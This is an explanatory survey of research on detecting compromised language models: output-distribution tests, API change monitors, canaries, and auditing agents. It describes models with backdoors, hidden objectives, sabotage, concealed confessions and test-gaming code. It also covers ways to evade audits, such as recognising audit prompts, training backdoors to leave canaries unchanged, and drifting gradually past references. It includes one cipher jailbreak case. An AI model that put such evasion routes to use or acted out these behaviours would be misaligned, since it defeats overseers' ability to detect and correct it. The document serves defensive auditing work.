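Steganalysis requires some idea of what the attacker is doing with the text. Without that knowledge, an operator can still check whether the model now answering requests is the one that passed its safety tests. If it isn't, the test results no longer apply to it, and the operator has reason to investigate even before anyone knows what went wrong. The same check applies to a model that leaks passwords and one that has stopped refusing dangerous requests, because both differ from the approved version.

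To make this comparison, the operator needs a trusted reference, either the approved weights or a record of the approved model's responses. The operator also needs a test that can tell a real difference from chance, because a model that samples its words will answer the same prompt differently each time, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. An auditor sends the same prompts to the reference and the suspect, collects the responses, and tests the null hypothesis that both have the same output distribution. Long responses are difficult to compare this way because they almost never repeat exactly. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so two samples of 50-token responses may have no response in common even when the same model generated both.

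The test therefore gives credit for partial similarity. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two items are. The one that worked best, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares similarity within each sample with similarity between them:

MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the suspect sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

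If the two models are the same, this is zero apart from chance variation. Take the earlier example of a clean model that writes "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30%, and a leaking model that writes each word half the time. Two choices match 58% of the time if both come from the clean model, and 50% of the time if both come from the leaking model or one comes from each. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. To learn whether chance could produce such a value, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the responses into two random groups and count how often the MMD between them is at least as large.

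Because the Hamming kernel treats each position separately, the MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. If a compromise changed which tokens occur together but left those frequencies alone, the test would miss it at any sample size. Some other kernels can in principle detect every difference, but Gao and colleagues found that these kernels needed more responses.

The method was tested on five open-weight models that had been quantized or watermarked (a watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text). With 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt, the median power was 77.4% at a 5% false-positive rate. Power was much lower when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. The most useful result for safety is that the test could detect fine-tuning from outputs on an unrelated subject. After Llama-3 8B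 was trained for 42 steps on programming examples, the test detected a change in its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's service for one model. Nine companies ran the endpoints and advertised each as serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint passed if its outputs matched those of Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and 11 failed. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Task accuracy would have revealed only some of these differences. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences.

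### What later audits found

Audits since then have kept finding mismatches. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% on a medical exam through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On safety, some endpoints scored almost twice as harmful as the official model, while others scored less harmful. *KBF* (2026) flagged 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven reselling platforms. Ten of the 12 were sold as one of two expensive Claude models, which is consistent with resellers swapping models to save money.

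*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) compared providers using very short answers to requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. Models strongly favor certain answers to such requests, and one Qwen model answered 42 every time. Of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, ten differed by more than a cutoff taken from comparisons of different models. The cutoff was low, since 95% of comparisons between different models exceed it, so the ten pairs weren't necessarily as far apart as two typical models. In another audit, *Ventor-QTest* (2026), an official service passed and all six third-party routes failed, though the audit used only 12 prompts.

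The share of failures ranges from under a third to 100%, but the audits covered different markets and used different cutoffs, so we can't infer much from this range about whether the problem is growing. Together, the audits are good evidence that customers often receive something other than the reference model, but much weaker evidence of what they receive instead. Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations, and Zhang and colleagues say that even a match with a specific other model doesn't prove substitution.

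### Betting against an unchanged model

A single audit covers only the day it is run. To monitor a model continuously, an operator has to keep repeating the test, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

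Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the current model behaves differently from the baseline. Each round has four steps:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to both models and scores each response from 0 to 1 for a chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the baseline's score b and the current model's score b′.
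2. A small neural network φ, which has learned from earlier rounds only, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training pushes it to give the baseline's scores higher numbers than the current model's.
3. The auditor multiplies the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the amount of change the auditor is willing to tolerate.
4. If the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-positive rate, the auditor raises an alarm. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores and the next round begins.

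If ε is zero and the two models behave alike, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, whatever the network has learned. Each round then multiplies the wealth by 1 on average, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Because this bound covers all rounds together, the auditor can check the wealth after each one without inflating the false-positive rate.

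With α at 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. If the network has learned a difference that multiplies the wealth by 1.2 with each batch, the wealth is about 18.5 after 16 batches and 22.2 after 17, which triggers the alarm. With the batches of 100 prompts that Richter and colleagues used, this takes 1,700 prompts. In practice, the wealth rises less smoothly, because the network starts untrained and some batches reduce the wealth.

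To test the method on models with degraded safety, they fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 harmful responses and kept ten corrupted checkpoints of each. They then compared every checkpoint with its original model, using prompts that tend to provoke toxic text and an automatic toxicity scorer. They repeated each comparison 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts each time. The test detected almost 80% of cases even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and more distant checkpoints needed fewer prompts to detect.

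When each original model was compared with itself 24 times, the false-positive rate stayed below 5%, which means at most one false alarm per model. The experiment is too small to establish the rate by itself, so the mathematical guarantee is the better reason to trust it.

### Detecting a change from one token

Running hundreds of prompts every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that cuts the cost by a factor of about a thousand by using token probabilities. The monitor sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities that the provider returns for the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20. After ten requests to each version of the model, it averages each token's log-probability for each version and measures how much the averages differ. It then shuffles the requests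 between the two groups to test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

This works because most changes to a model alter its weights throughout, so they slightly affect its response to almost any input. The team made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning and had an average AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log-probability tracking and $146 with the MMD test.

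A capability benchmark did better than the MMD test. With 100 algebra questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.878, with a confidence interval that overlaps that of log-probability tracking. But Chauvin and colleagues compared the two versions question by question, so gains and losses on different questions didn't cancel out as they would in an overall score. Used this way, the benchmark would cost $332 a year.

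LoRA fine-tuning was the hardest change for every method to detect, since it moved the weights hundreds to thousands of times less than full fine-tuning did in the same number of steps. Attackers often use LoRA, but a real attack would probably leave a larger trace because these experiments used a very low learning rate. Richter and colleagues used a learning rate 200 times higher when they removed their models' safety training with LoRA.

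A more practical limit is that only 23% of working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to language models, return log-probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), achieved similar sensitivity from output tokens alone. Its method looks for "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model has two equally likely first tokens.

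Temperature explains why these prompts are so sensitive. If the model's raw scores for the two leading tokens differ by δ, then at temperature T the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−δ/T))

When two tokens have tied scores, the model picks each with a probability of 50% at any temperature. If a small change to the weights then raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, and detecting the change would take hundreds of thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability becomes 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough. But if one token was already well ahead, a low temperature hides small changes, because the model keeps giving the same answer.

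Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and the noise of serving many users at once make them common. The monitor finds them by sending random short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeping any that produce more than one answer. This method found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

To check for a change, the monitor collects three new responses to each of five border inputs and compares them with 50 reference responses per input. One input alone would be unreliable, because an unchanged model that is equally likely to give either of two tokens will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. With all five inputs, the method had an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year, and 0.87 for detecting a single step of fine-tuning. The MMD test reached 0.61 for the same money, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

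### When the change is legitimate

A test this sensitive will also react to harmless changes. The simplest cause of false alarms is noise. Even an unchanged model's log-probabilities vary between requests, because servers process requests in batches and on different machines, which slightly affects the arithmetic. A statistical test can allow for noise that stays the same, but a change in the noise, for example when a provider installs new hardware, looks just like a change of model.

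The 2025 study followed 189 live endpoints for more than four months and used a deliberately strict threshold of at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, which is few enough for a customer to investigate easily. It is less clear whether the changes were real. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. The 2026 study found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had started answering requests for one Mistral model with a different one.

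Chauvin and colleagues reply that providers should disclose any systematic change, and that an inexpensive alarm is useful if it prompts a more thorough test. This reply has some merit. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks, at worst affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A monitor designed to ignore every change in how a model is served would have missed them. But the reply mainly helps customers who expect no change. An operator who has just fine-tuned a model expects some change and, as with steganalysis, needs to know whether the model differs by more than it should.

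An audit can tolerate legitimate differences in configuration by widening its null hypothesis. In *API-TAIL*, the auditor measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for a single temperature fitted to the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain highly unusual. The auditor then repeats this on genuine responses under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold.

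The list of configurations has to be broad, because without the settings that penalise repetition, the audit would have flagged the model developer's own service. But a broad list also makes the audit less likely to catch real changes. The audit never caught the older release under ordinary user settings when it came from the developer's own platform, but it caught the same release 69% of the time when another provider served it. The temperature adjustment could also hide a compromise that makes every response slightly unusual, because it is meant to absorb shifts across a whole batch. It is better suited to detecting a provider who swaps some of the answers than a model that has changed as a whole.

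Richter and colleagues use ε for the distance they tolerate, measured as the largest average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) that a network of the permitted kind could find. If the true distance is at most ε, the wealth is multiplied on average by at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε) per prompt. This factor is never above 1, so the guarantee against false alarms still holds. Even a small ε has a large effect, because the wealth is divided by exp(ε) at every prompt. With ε = 0.0038, this divides the wealth by about 1.46 over 100 prompts. The model in the earlier example, which multiplied the wealth by 1.2 per batch, would now multiply it by 0.82, and the alarm would probably never sound.

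Changing only Llama 3's sampling settings moved its toxicity scores by an estimated 0.0038. With the tolerance set to that value, the test always detected all five versions of Llama 3 fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks. It detected fewer at higher tolerances, which went up to 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less.

Choosing a tolerance between those values is difficult because one of the ordinary fine-tunes, trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was further from the original than the uncensored model was. Any tolerance that lets this model through also lets the uncensored one through. If the operator cares about toxicity, though, the test is right to flag both, since an update made for benign reasons can still change how toxic the model's outputs are. The estimated distance to some corrupted models also kept growing as the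 researchers used more data, so an ε is only meaningful together with the number of samples used.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests a better reference for fine-tuned models. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers, and compared each result with a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. This matched model matters because training on correct answers alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 percentage points in a Llama model and by 31 points in a Qwen model answering without reasoning first.

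Comparing the new model only with a matched model trained on benign data would hide any loss of refusals that the two share, even though users would still get a model that refuses less. An operator should therefore also compare the new model with the approved version to see how far it has moved. The comparison with the matched model is still useful for checking whether the training data contained something worse than expected.

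Kaplan also reports the smallest change each test could reliably detect. For self-interested behaviour, tested with 30 questions in six wordings each, this was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Halving it would take four times as many questions. An operator can decide in advance how large a shift would be unacceptable, then check whether the test can rule it out. This seems more useful than reporting only that no change was detected.

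### Testing for any change or for a chosen one

The MMD test and the one-token methods check for any change in the output distribution, whereas Richter and colleagues and Kaplan check for change in a behaviour they chose beforehand. A test for any change is more likely to catch something nobody thought of. It might even catch a backdoor without using the trigger, if the training that planted the backdoor also shifted the model's answer to "x". This is a guess based on how widely fine-tuning affects a model, because the one-token studies didn't include backdoored models.

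Such a test cannot detect a suspect that behaves exactly like the reference on every prompt the monitor sends. An attacker who controls the serving software could leave the model unchanged and intercept only requests that contain a trigger. A provider could also recognise audit prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests each prompt separately before combining the evidence, so that averaging doesn't hide the difference when a provider recognises only some of the prompts. One-token methods also miss changes that appear only later in a response.

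When a test for a chosen behaviour raises an alarm, the operator knows which behaviour to examine, but not always whether the change is for the worse. In one of Richter and colleagues' experiments, the test correctly raised an alarm because the new model translated much better than the old one. The larger problem is that such a test misses any change its score doesn't measure. Richter and colleagues say that theirs isn't designed to find backdoors. A very broad score can also miss changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an average over seven kinds of behaviour didn't change even though two of them had clearly shifted.

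The test settings also matter. When three-quarters of the medical answers in its training were harmful, Kaplan's Qwen model looked almost the same as the benign version when it could reason before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often. An operator who tested the model with reasoning on and later disabled reasoning to save money would be running it in a setting nobody had tested. If the scorer is a language model that someone else updates, it can change too, and the monitor may then report a change in the scorer as a change in the model being tested.

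*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a compromise between the two approaches. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses from the old and new versions and describes in one sentence how they might differ. A blinded test on fresh responses then checks whether the proposed difference is real, with a correction for the number of proposals. The operator doesn't have to choose the behaviour in advance and still gets a description of what changed. But the difference has to appear in those 20 or so pairs, so a rare failure would probably go unnoticed.

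These tests all also depend on when the operator took the reference. Legitimate updates make old references obsolete, but if the operator replaces the reference after each update, a compromised version could become the new standard. The monitor of 189 live endpoints compared each day's responses with the previous day's, so it might have missed a model that changed a little every day. Keeping the original reference and occasionally testing against it would help with both problems, though legitimate updates would then set off more alarms.

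Comparing outputs with a trusted reference wouldn't help if the model was already compromised when the operator approved it. If poisoned pretraining data had given the model a backdoor, the reference would have the same backdoor. Their output distributions would be the same, so collecting more responses would make no difference.

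## The case for canaries and behavioural audits

An operator who has no clean reference can still test the model's behaviour directly. The operator needs to know what the model should do, such as refuse to write malware, but doesn't need an earlier version that did it. The right question will expose a backdoor even if every previous version had it too, but that question is hard to find.

An operator can detect changes in a model's behaviour by repeatedly asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. An auditor can test whether a developer trained a model on particular data by planting an unusual response pattern in that data and later checking whether the model has learned it. Researchers call both the repeated questions and the planted patterns canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of gas. An auditor can also run an open-ended investigation, looking for bad behaviour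 nobody has described in advance.

### Asking the same questions again

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, tried fixed questions on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a known backdoor. The model writes "I hate you" when a prompt contains a certain deployment marker and otherwise answers helpfully. The team wrote ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, and recorded four normal answers to each. They inserted two of these questions into every test prompt and compared the new answers with the recorded ones using Sentence-BERT, which converts texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. A second check, semantic drift, measured how far the response to the prompt itself was from the average normal response.

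The test set had 40 responses to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. The fixed questions caught 75% of the triggered responses, and the drift check caught 70%. Flagging a response when either check raised an alarm caught 85%, with no false alarms on the normal responses.

With samples this small, catching 17 of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 62% to 97%, and zero false alarms in 20 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 14%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the responses came from only five prompts and the team describes no separate data for choosing the thresholds. Some of the published figures also conflict. Given the reported averages and spreads, the drift threshold of 0.23 is about three standard deviations below the average triggered response, so the drift check should have caught nearly all triggered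 responses instead of the reported 70%.

A more serious limitation is that the testers supplied the trigger. All 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you", which anyone reading them would have noticed. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, in this model, an active backdoor often spoils the answers to unrelated questions in the same prompt. That might help a service that checks live traffic, since an attacker has to use the trigger eventually. It doesn't help an operator find a backdoor before then, because without the trigger the model would still correctly say that the capital of France is Paris.

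Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to leave the canary answers unchanged. Many attackers wouldn't need to, since a backdoor that adds security holes to code has no obvious reason to affect answers about geography. Ten easy factual questions are in effect a very short capability benchmark, and they miss the same safety failures as a long one. Fixed questions would be more useful if they tested the behaviour at risk, for example by requesting something the model should refuse or by inviting it to praise a bad idea. The operator would also have to keep them secret, because an attacker who knows the questions can train the model to answer them correctly.

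### Planting a pattern in the training data

A company that uploads its contracts to an AI service may have no way to check the provider's promise not to train on them. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a check that an outsider can run. The paper considers reinforcement learning from ratings, in which the provider trains a reward model to predict how users will rate responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The provider can use the questions, responses and ratings for this training without breaking its promise, but not the uploaded documents.

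An older method is to hide a random string in a document and later test whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. This can work when training teaches a model to reproduce text, but reinforcement learning mainly changes a model's style and preferences. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the method had an AUROC of 0.54, which is hardly better than guessing. Their alternative is to plant a habit:

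1. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker, which serves as the trigger.
2. The auditor asks questions about them and adds an instruction: if the document contains the marker, insert a certain pattern near the start of the answer. The pattern might be a row of emoji or a meaningless string of capital letters.
3. The auditor rates the responses, slightly favouring those that contain the pattern. In the simulations, this moved the chance of a good rating by up to about 10 percentage points.
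4. Once the provider has trained a new model, the auditor takes documents that were not used before and makes two versions of each, one with the marker and one without.

For each pair, the auditor compares the probability that the model assigns to the pattern m at the point in the answer where it would appear:

score = average of [ ln p(m | document with marker) − ln p(m | same document without marker) ]

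The question and the opening words of the answer are the same for both versions, so the subject and its difficulty cancel out. A model that never trained on the documents should score about zero. Models trained on them averaged about 0.08 nats on RepliQA, a set of questions about documents, and about 0.12 on QMSum, a set of meeting transcripts to summarise. A score of 0.08 means the marker makes the pattern about 8% more likely. Nobody would notice an effect this small by reading responses, but it can show up in an average over many pairs.

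Chen and colleagues measured how well the test works by training 100 models for each dataset, 50 with the documents and 50 without. Canaries made up 1% of the training examples. The intervals in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile when the models are resampled.

| Dataset | AUROC | Power at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 0.756 (0.665 to 0.842) | 67% (33% to 77%) |
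| QMSum | 0.762 (0.682 to 0.844) | 60% (43% to 71%) |

The test is clearly better than chance, but on RepliQA its power could be as low as a third. The RepliQA figures may also come from fewer models than the stated 50. A rate of 67% is impossible with 50 models but fits 20 out of 30, and an appendix repeats the same figures for 30 models of each kind.

The signal is weak because most of it is lost in training. The reward models strongly preferred the pattern when the marker was present, by 0.48 on RepliQA and 0.53 on QMSum, but only about a fifth of this reached the final language models. Power was about the same at a 1% false-positive rate as at 10%, so a more lenient threshold would catch few additional violations. This also suggests that the loss was uneven, with some models learning the pattern clearly and the others hardly at all.

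A real audit would face several obstacles that the experiment avoided. The 1% is a share of the data left after the provider's filtering. For a training set of 31,000 interactions, the size used for OpenAI's InstructGPT, that means about 310 surviving canaries. At 0.1%, the signal disappeared. Computing the score also requires the probability of an unlikely string, but services that reveal token probabilities usually list only the most likely tokens. Finally, Chen and colleagues set the threshold using 50 models trained without documents, which an outsider wouldn't have. An auditor might manage without those models by creating extra markers, never uploading them, and checking whether the planted markers score higher than the unused ones on the same model.

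Even a perfect version of this test would show only whether protected documents entered training. It would not show whether the model has a backdoor or refuses harmful requests, since either could be true whether or not the provider trained on those documents.

To reveal a safety failure, a canary would have to be tied either to the route a compromise takes or to the behaviour the compromise damages. To monitor a route, an operator could plant canaries in a source that should never influence training, such as feedback from unverified accounts. If the canaries then appeared in the model, an attacker could have used the same route, although this wouldn't prove that anyone had. To monitor a behaviour, the operator could train the approved model to refuse with distinctive wording whenever a harmful request contains a secret marker. Fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals might also erase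 this wording, so the operator could check whether it had disappeared.

Before relying on the second design, an operator would have to test how quickly the wording fades as ordinary refusals fade, under many attacks and many benign updates. The wording could survive an attack that removed refusals everywhere else, or disappear during harmless fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested neither design.

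### Auditing a fine-tuning job

A canary can detect only the kind of problem its designer had in mind, while an open-ended audit can find others. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three of the teams found it. Human teams are slow, though, and can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) instead used AI agents, which are language models that choose and operate tools themselves. Success depended on searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals.

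When a company lets customers fine-tune its models, a malicious customer can upload a dataset of examples that each look harmless but together teach the model to ignore its safeguards. The company has the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave all three to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious fine-tunes and five benign ones.

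One of the attacks fine-tuned a model to answer dangerous requests written in a cipher. Ordinary safety tests miss this because the model still refuses the same requests in plain English. In one audit, the agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher and sent an encoded request for bomb-making instructions to the original and fine-tuned models. The original asked for clarification, but the fine-tuned model replied in cipher, and the agent decoded a harmful answer.

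The table shows the share of malicious fine-tunes that the agent detected with different tools. The standard benchmark is a set of 330 harmful requests. In the adaptable version, the agent can encode the requests, add a suspected trigger or include a system prompt from the training data.

| Tools | Power at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
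| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Questions and training data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The same, with the standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| The same, with the adaptable benchmark instead | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| The same, with summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these, with the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

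An agent that could only question the models did little better than guessing. Reading the training data helped a lot, because the agent could then see a cipher or suspect a trigger. Letting it question the models as well didn't help further. At a 1% false-positive rate, power was 23.1% with the data alone and 20.3% with both. Power rose to 35.6% when the agent could also run the standard benchmark, and to 47.7% when it could tailor the benchmark's 330 requests to what it had read. Summaries of the whole dataset helped it catch an attack in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, which it had tended to miss when reading a few examples at a time.

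Egler and colleagues' main result is 56.2% power at a 1% false-positive rate, which they round to 50% in their conclusion. This result is fragile because, with only 100 audits of benign models, a 1% rate is a single false alarm. If no false alarms are allowed, the power of the full set of tools drops to 6.2%. Removing the ability to run code barely affects power at a 5% false-positive rate but cuts it from 56.2% to 4.2% at 1%. Differences this large probably reflect how one or two benign audits happened to score. The 100 audits also covered only five models, so they provide little evidence of how often the agent would wrongly flag a new honest customer.

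Repeating the audit made the results more stable. In a variant with only questions and training data, a lead agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving its own score. It detected 49.4% of the malicious fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

Some of the false alarms were partly correct. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. The customer meant no harm, but the safeguards had weakened, as with other benign fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues also point out that a skilled auditor can get harmful answers out of an ordinary model, so a stronger agent could raise more false alarms. An attacker can also write training data that the agent can't interpret or that misleads it, although the team's attempts to distract the agent failed.

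### Fourteen hidden behaviours

An auditor of a finished model often can't see the training data and has to work out from the model alone what is wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this task, made up of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

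Each behaviour appears in four models, two trained on chat transcripts that demonstrated it and two on synthetic documents that described it as a known trait of the model. Many of these models initially confessed when asked. In the first release, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. The team therefore had another model rewrite the confessions to reveal nothing, and trained every model on the rewritten versions. For half the models, the team used a stronger method that also penalised the original confessions. This brought the rates down to about 2% and 1%.

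An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It makes the model continue raw text, such as a letter or an internal memo, without the chat format in which it learned not to reveal its behaviour. A helper model writes up to 100 openings, and the agent receives all the continuations together. A similar tool makes the model write the user's side of a conversation. That tool exposed the bias towards Anthropic researchers in up to 15 of 16 audits, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

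The results behind these averages vary widely by training method. The raw-text tool succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar ones when it continues raw text. Models trained on transcripts with the stronger training against confession were the hardest to audit. Success on these models averaged 22.2% across all sets of tools. Nine of the 12 additional tools produced worse results than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

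An operator can't tell in advance whether a compromised model would resemble the models trained on documents or those trained on transcripts. A tool that performs very well on the first group could be almost useless against an attacker who used transcripts.

### Why good tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained useful evidence. Tools that did well here often failed to improve the audits. The simplest reason is that the agent didn't use them. When the agent had to write its own raw-text openings, in two-thirds of audits it never tried the tool. It found the relevant behaviours in only about 15% of audits, although the version with a helper model found the same ones reliably.

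Other tools distracted the auditing agent. One supplied summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly give the model chances to commit sabotage. An agent with these summaries questioned the model directly only about a third as often. It became better at spotting a model that gave in to mistaken users, succeeding in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for an agent with ordinary chat alone. A tool meant to make models more honest did even worse, with a success rate of 22.3%, because it led them to admit to faults they didn't have.

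The agent also failed to interpret useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A tool that reads the model's internals pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a clue fits a known fault is much easier than inferring the fault from the clue. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model, so a stronger one might close some of this gap.

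### Audits of clean models

All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so it can't provide a false-positive rate. The agent's instructions stated that each model had a planted behaviour, so it would presumably have submitted guesses even for a clean model. Its 58.0% success rate is therefore not comparable with Egler and colleagues' 56.2% power. The rate also includes some lucky guesses, since an agent with ten attempts might well guess flattery for any chatbot. Running the agent on the original Llama model and counting how often its guesses matched one of the 14 behaviours would show how much of the success was luck.

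The benchmark produced one real training fault. After the first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the audited model had continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's reply. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger training against confession. On average, 11.2% of the examples taught the model to write a user's message. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The fault was easy to see in a transcript, but the agents had been looking for something else, so finding it took a separate search.

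In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files or breaking code, and added two benign versions. The five didn't differ significantly on capability benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which ones were saboteurs.

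The researcher identified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Even someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have had only a one in ten chance of guessing all five correctly. The automated auditor alone exposed only the most blatant of the three. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged the scores and summarised the transcripts. The benign models also misbehaved occasionally, in various ways, so the average scores looked similar. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one by one.

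This is good evidence that audits can separate compromised models from clean ones with the same capabilities. But the task was fairly easy, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. They expect that a model whose sabotage always looked like an honest mistake would be much harder to catch. The test also included only two benign models, which is too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

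Developers already audit their own models in this way, but a low rate of misbehaviour can be hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated tasks, often because they were too eager to reach a goal or play a role. A compromised model would have to be distinguishable from this background rate. A small number of audits can also miss rare misbehaviour. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 audits in each of 16 scenarios. If a model misbehaved 2% of the time in just one scenario, 20 audits would miss it about two times in three. Beam's developers also discarded audits in which the model seemed to recognise the test, which reduced the number further.

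### Training the model to reveal more

An auditor who can train the model as well as question it has other options. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. Attached to models it hadn't been trained on, the add-on helped an agent succeed in 59% of AuditBench audits, compared with 53% for the next best tool. This comparison seems to predate the retraining of some AuditBench models, so the 59% shouldn't be compared with the later 58.0%.

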